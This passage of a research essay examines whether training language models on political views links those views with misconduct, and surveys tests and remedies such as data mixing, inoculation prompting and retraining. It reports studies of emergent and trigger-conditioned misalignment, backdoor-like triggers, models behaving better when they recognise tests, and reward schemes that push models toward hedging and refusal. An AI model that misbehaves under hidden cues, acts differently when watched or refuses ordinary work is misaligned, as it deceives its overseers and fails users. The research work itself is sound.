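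This resembles the reverse test, since it pushes a model toward harm and then looks at its politics. Siu and colleagues found notable side effects on social behaviours, such as flattering users and claiming human traits, but relatively small ones on reasoning and common misconceptions. They warn that their aggregate results can hide shifts on specific political issues.

The benchmark has two weaknesses as a test for bundling. Steering a model to comply with harmful requests mainly stops it from refusing, and a model that no longer refuses isn't necessarily malicious, as the comparison between jailbroken and insecure-code models showed. The study also never steered a model's politics to see whether harm increased. Adding this test would be fairly simple, because the statement pairs can supply a steering direction for each side.

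A side effect can also come from a crude steering method. The method that changed the target behaviour most also had the most side effects, and steering only on relevant prompts often reduced them with little loss of the intended effect. A link between politics and harm would be more convincing if it appeared with several methods and was larger than the side effects of steering toward an unrelated opinion.

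### A cheap preview

A developer can preview the effects of training by putting a few training examples in the prompt, but when Graham and colleagues tried this, the preview got the direction of the effect on criminal justice wrong.

They also tried the method on data from two other studies. In one, fine-tuning a model to claim that it was conscious changed its preferences on other matters. Those preferences appeared in 31.5 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers and 27.4 per cent of the prompted model's, so the preview worked well. Simply telling the model to play a conscious AI produced them in 82.3 per cent of answers, a large overestimate.

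The other dataset was the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment. Putting examples of it in the prompt did not produce broad misalignment, which Graham and colleagues attribute to safety training that prompting can't override. This is a serious drawback for detecting bundling. A developer could learn from a preview that training on tax policy will also shift the model's views on crime, but a preview that shows no deception would be very little evidence that the training won't make the model deceptive.

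### What outsiders can do

Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's paid service, without access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). An outsider with this access can run all of the full test except the comparison of internal directions. But the company can withdraw the model or change the service, which would make the results hard to repeat. It may also block the harmful data that the reverse test needs.

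Where a company offers no fine-tuning, outsiders can only vary the prompt. The most useful comparison is between users who reveal different politics and then make the same non-political request, such as asking for help with a medicine or a suspicious contract. If the model lied more to one group, or withheld help that it gave the other, that would suggest it treats that group's politics as a warning sign. The comparison would not show how training a model on those politics affects it. A small set of mirrored requests, like the one on the site The Stochastic Parrot, is mainly useful for finding pairs that deserve a larger test. When the site repeated some of its pairs, it found stronger evidence of uneven answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna than from Claude, for which it retested only one pair.

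Volunteers can help test the products people actually use. The Princeton team's browser extension recorded answers from real accounts, and participants could hide anything private before sharing their data. Researchers could use the same design to send non-political requests and compare how honestly the chatbot answers Democrats and Republicans. Even with memory turned off, however, models can often still access a user's full name and approximate location, according to CITP Blog.

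Researchers can run every step of the test on open models, including the internal measurements, but a result from a small open model may not hold for a large commercial one. Companies are in the best position to run the full test. An outsider could write the matched pairs and keep them secret until the company had trained its model, so that the company couldn't prepare for them.

### What a careful test could still miss

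Most existing categories are American. Anthropic's test mainly covers current American politics, and OpenAI began with American English, although it says early results show the same main kinds of bias in other regions. Even so, which opinions go together could differ between countries. In a country where people who want stricter sexual morality usually also want more redistribution, a "right-leaning" dataset that combined traditional morality with tax cuts would represent few people. Researchers there should write their own pairs and test one issue at a time.

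A comparison of left and right also misses views that belong to neither. If models treat unpopular opinions as suspect, the effect could be equally large on both sides, and the comparison would not show it. The same calculation can be used to compare popular views with unpopular ones.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges, as a limitation of its own risk assessment, that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in some settings.

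In the invented example, suppose every copy recognised two thirds of the tasks as tests and behaved well on those. The rates of 9, 7 and 5 per cent would fall to 3, 2.3 and 1.7, and the shared effect would shrink from 3 points to 1. If political training changed how often a copy recognised tests, the results could instead overstate a difference, because one side's copies might look worse without being worse in ordinary use. Tasks taken from real work are harder to recognise as tests, and researchers can check a model's written reasoning for remarks about being graded. Neither precaution is complete, since a model can still recognise a realistic task as a test and not mention it.

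Finally, a bundling test can detect changes only in the behaviors researchers think to measure. Graham and colleagues chose their categories by hand and acknowledge that they would miss a shift on any subject they hadn't anticipated. For example, a test could show no increase in deception or bad medical advice even though the model had become more willing to help someone stalk a former partner.

One remedy is to give a judge model large numbers of unlabelled answers from two kinds of copy and ask how the two sets differ. This will produce false leads, because if researchers test 40 behaviours and training has changed none of them, about two will look significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Researchers should therefore count a difference only if it appears again in newly trained copies.

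## How can training keep political views and misconduct apart?

Researchers have several ways to stop narrow training from changing a model's whole character, but nobody appears to have tested whether they stop a model from linking political views with misconduct. The evidence comes from two related problems, emergent misalignment and the spread of a political stance to other topics. Most of the remedies work on ordinary questions, but with several of them the misconduct returns when a question resembles the training data.

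### Mixing in ordinary data

The simplest remedy is to mix generic answers into the partisan data. Graham and colleagues repeated their economics training after adding 200 answers about programming, productivity and everyday tasks to the 200 economics answers. The table shows the average shift across ten political and cultural categories, with the number of categories that shifted significantly in brackets.

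| Training data | Economics only | Mixed one to one |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | −0.20 (10 of 10) | −0.02 (2 of 10) |
| Left-leaning economics | +0.20 (10 of 10) | +0.10 (10 of 10) |

Mixing almost removed the shift to the right, leaving significant effects only on the topics of the environment and science, but it just halved the shift to the left. Graham and colleagues think this is because GPT-4.1 already leans left, so mixing does more to weaken the effect of data that pushes it right. If so, a model that leans right should show the opposite pattern, but nobody has checked this.

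Mixing also lowered the right-leaning model's score on the hard-right prompts from 0.40 to 0.22, close to the original model's 0.14. The study describes the left-leaning model's extremity as unchanged by mixing, but that comparison also used the hard-right prompts. The left-leaning model had never scored above the original on those prompts, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether mixing reduces left-wing extremism.

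If a model infers a character from its training data, an extra example helps only if good and bad characters would respond to it differently. Generic data may not be the best thing to add, because a malicious person and a kind one might explain how to sort a spreadsheet in the same way. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) therefore proposes choosing safe examples that a model with a bad persona would predict poorly. In political data, such an example might be a partisan who admits that the other side is right about a fact.

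### When mixing hides the problem

A model trained on a mix of harmful and harmless data can pass the usual tests and still misbehave in particular contexts. *Conditional misalignment* describes models trained on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When fish dishes made up 20 per cent of the data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a question about being bored on a road trip was changed to mention a fishing trip instead, 8.7 per cent of the answers were misaligned.

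The same thing happened with insecure code. After training on one part insecure code to four parts good chat data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of ordinary questions. The rate rose to 22.3 per cent when the model was told to format its answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding data.

Adding good data can even create the problem. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained small models on data with a trigger, such as a user called Michael, and then added similar data without it. The table shows how often one model, Qwen3 8B, displayed the unwanted behaviour when the trigger was present.

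| Unwanted behaviour | Triggered data only | With clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Talking like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. Every triggered example contains both the trigger and the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, so these examples alone don't show which of the two goes with the behaviour. Training tends to link the behaviour to the task, so the model behaves normally in ordinary conversation. The clean examples contain the same task without the behaviour, which rules out the task and leaves the trigger as the feature linked to the behaviour.

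The effect was strongest when the clean data closely matched the rest of the data, and unrelated instructions alone did not produce it. This makes the generic answers in the economics experiment somewhat less worrying. The risk would be greater if a company trained one model to give free-market answers when the prompt names a particular client and balanced answers to similar questions for everyone else. Any misconduct the model learned along with the free-market view might then appear only when the prompt names that client, and a test without the name would miss it.

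### Telling the model why the data looks as it does

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction during training to behave badly, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and removes it before release. The instruction is meant to explain the insecure code in the training data, so that the code is weaker evidence about the Assistant's own character.

This works well on ordinary questions, but the misalignment can return under other instructions. *Conditional misalignment* reports that GPT-4.1 trained this way gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". It did so especially often when instructed to tell it like it is, without fear of offending politically correct people. This instruction had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code. xAI blamed a very similarly worded instruction for Grok's antisemitic posts.

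This is weak evidence of a link between a political attitude and malice, because instructions to seek the truth also brought out misalignment, and a willingness to offend isn't a contested position. A better test would compare instructions to argue for lower taxes with instructions to argue for higher taxes.

The finding also qualifies an earlier result, that training on insecure code causes almost no misalignment when the user asks for the code and gives a good reason. When the test questions were also presented as material for a class, GPT-4.1 trained on such requests gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time, compared with only 0.3 per cent for GPT-4o.

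Inoculation is more reliable when the model trains on answers it wrote itself. In an experiment with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, the exact training instruction brought out misalignment in 11.6 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers when it had written the training data itself, compared with 21.6 per cent when another model had written it. With self-written data, instructions similar or opposite to the training instruction no longer had any effect. This didn't work for every model.

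For political data, the instruction could say that the user asked for the free-market side of the argument. The answers should then be weaker evidence about the Assistant's character, but the model might also stop taking that side unless asked. That would suit a general chatbot but not a client who wants free-market answers by default.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, studied this problem using non-political traits. Their training data combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as giving historical context and giving dangerous advice about extreme sports. Only the wanted trait appeared in 5 per cent of the examples. The researchers repeated these clean examples until the repeats made up a quarter of the training, paired them with a variety of ordinary instructions, and used the inoculation prompt for the rest.

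On average across six combinations of models and traits, this method kept more of the wanted trait than ordinary inoculation did and let through less of the unwanted one. It also lowered emergent misalignment in all three cases that involved harmful advice. But the clean examples had to show the wanted trait. When the aim was to teach a model French but not writing in capitals, neutral examples left it using hardly more French than before training.

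Mistakes in sorting the examples can undo much of the benefit. Treating a bad example as clean let through much more of the unwanted trait, while inoculating a clean example did little harm. A developer who can't tell whether a partisan answer is fair or contemptuous should therefore inoculate it.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues also tried pairing the inoculation prompt with good answers. Bad behaviour under that prompt fell roughly in proportion to the share of good answers. Clarke and colleagues found that good examples without the trigger could strengthen the trigger's effect, so whether the good behaviour appears alongside the cue seems to matter a lot. If the cue is a political view, neutral answers from well-behaved characters may not be enough, and the training data may need to include people who hold the view behaving well.

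Other versions of inoculation don't use a prompt. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes training a model with a small attached module that already has the unwanted trait, then removing the module. The basic version strongly suppressed the trait but kept less of the wanted behaviour than inoculation prompting did.

### Retraining afterwards

A developer can also try to repair a model that has already become misaligned. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that 120 examples of secure code were enough to reduce misalignment to zero in a model trained on insecure code. Good data on unrelated subjects could also reverse misalignment.

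That result came from ordinary questions. *Conditional misalignment* repeats the repair with 10,000 examples of good chat data and also tests the model with the Python instruction. With the instruction, the retrained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent without it and 22.3 per cent after mixing. The amounts of data differed, so the comparison with mixing isn't exact, but later retraining looks safer.

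Choosing data to repair a partisan model is harder. Balanced economics answers might undo the viewpoint the client wanted. Ordinary chat data might preserve it, but nobody has reported whether political opinions and misconduct fade at the same rate. An experiment could retrain the model trained on right-leaning business advice in small steps, measuring after each step its political views and whether it still objects to dangerous plans.

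Another option is to freeze the general political neurons during the original training, as Zhang and colleagues did. Freezing these neurons preserved the stance on the trained topic but only partly limited the spread to other topics. They didn't test whether it also limits misconduct.

### Supplying the missing example

If a model associates a view with misconduct because its training data contains too few decent characters who hold that view, the obvious remedy is to add more. The data could include a supporter of lower immigration who warns a stranger about a bad contract, or a socialist who corrects a flattering error about a socialist government. Holding the view would then be weaker evidence of bad character. In the invented example about tax opinions, raising the starting probability of the benign character who holds the view from 0.0001 to 0.0017 would cut the hostile character's final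 probability from 15 per cent to 1 per cent.

No published study appears to have tried this with political views. The closest evidence comes from Dymkiewicz and colleagues, who used a few examples that showed the wanted trait without the unwanted one. *Positive Alignment* (2026) makes a related suggestion, to add more ethical frameworks from different cultures to the training data, but doesn't test it.

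Other research suggests how such characters should be written. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on short stories about people. In one set of 6,000 stories, only 100 showed a helpful character who gave subtly harmful advice after being insulted. After training on this set, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. So a few stories can change the Assistant's behaviour, even when they contain no AIs.

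The Assistant also picked up more from characters who resembled it. It copied helpful characters more than dismissive ones, and people from elite universities more than otherwise identical people from other universities. If a developer wrote the progressives as Yale professors and the conservatives as gruff farmers, the Assistant would probably pick up more from the progressives. The characters who hold each political view should have a similar range of jobs, manners and education.

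The characters also need to get their facts right. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) measured how strongly 20 datasets activated a direction for dishonesty in a small model before any fine-tuning. Within each subject, activation tended to rise as the data became more wrong, with a typical rank correlation of 0.80. If one side's characters made more factual errors, a model might link that side with dishonesty.

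Documents about well-behaved AI assistants with various political views might work better than stories about people. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), a model trained on documents that described AI assistants as compassionate toward animals became noticeably more compassionate than one trained on documents that didn't link compassion to AI. But documents about AI assistants would also be more likely to give the Assistant the political views they describe.

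Researchers could test the proposal directly by training one copy of a model on stories about helpful people with varied politics, and another on the same stories with the politics removed. They would then fine-tune both on the same partisan economics answers. If the proposal is right, the first copy should show less misconduct than the second.

### Safety data carry a worldview

The written principles, or constitution, that a developer chooses also affect which views a model associates with good conduct. Del Pinal and colleagues, who found that narrow safety training can make a model safer in general, compared four constitutions. Three used different standards for judging acts: their results, moral rules, and the virtues they express. The fourth required the model to be subordinate to humans.

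Another model used each constitution to criticise and revise answers to harmful requests. For the narrow tests, the training data contained 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 revised answers about either harassment or illegal acts. The original model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave unsafe responses more than 90 per cent of the time. Even the least safe of the narrowly trained models, the subordinate one trained on harassment, did so about 56 percentage points less often.

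The researchers used 360 questions about moral beliefs to measure how far each model had adopted the outlook in its constitution. The shift was clearest for the rule-based and results-based constitutions. The result for the virtue-ethics constitution is weaker evidence of a change, because the original model already tended to agree with virtue ethics. The subordinate models matched their constitution least well, partly because the one trained on general safety data hedged a lot.

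Safety data therefore express a worldview, even when every worldview tested leads to the same refusal. A refusal to help someone harass a colleague usually includes a reason, and a model can learn more from the reason than from the refusal. The answer might describe harassment as an abuse of structural power or as a failure of personal decency. Training on thousands of answers that give only one of these kinds of reason could plausibly teach a model to associate good conduct with one side of politics. This is an inference, and the study used only one small model.

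A developer could reduce this risk by varying the reasons, or by using reasons that people on all sides accept, though someone still has to choose them. The choice of reasons can also affect safety. The virtue-based model was the safest after training on general safety data, but the results-based model was the safest of those trained only on harassment data. A developer who varied the reasons would need to check that the model was still safe on subjects outside the training data.

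### What the remedies could cost

A model trained to stay out of politics altogether may still have political associations even if its answers are neutral, since Tam found that alignment training left the partisan direction inside Llama intact. If training penalises every polite political answer, it may also make decent partisans rarer in the model, which is when the model is most likely to bundle political views with misconduct.

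Phan and colleagues found that rewarding balance alone makes a model more likely to hedge and refuse, while rewarding helpfulness alone makes it more likely to argue uncritically for whatever the user asked for. On questions that test for balance, they therefore set the reward by multiplying a balance score by a helpfulness score, so an evasive answer earns little however balanced it is.

With about 1,000 training prompts, this raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's consistency of tone and framing from 21 to 62 per cent, and its helpfulness score from 52 to 95 per cent. Another company's model graded the results, so the improvement wasn't just overfitting to the grader used in training. The prompts mostly concerned American and other Western politics, and the study didn't test whether the model behaved better if someone later trained it on partisan answers.

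Training on varied political characters has the opposite risk. A model that can argue sincerely for many positions may become more persuasive, or adopt whichever position the user seems to hold. Some stories could include people who politely disagree with their own side, which might discourage flattery. The developer could then check whether the model's answers change when users reveal different politics.

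Keeping the opinions in stories, and out of the Assistant's own answers, might also help, but it isn't guaranteed to. In *Story Imprinting*, a model became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks after reading about people whose body language suggested they disliked such tasks. A model could adopt a character's politics in the same way, even if the character never argues for them.
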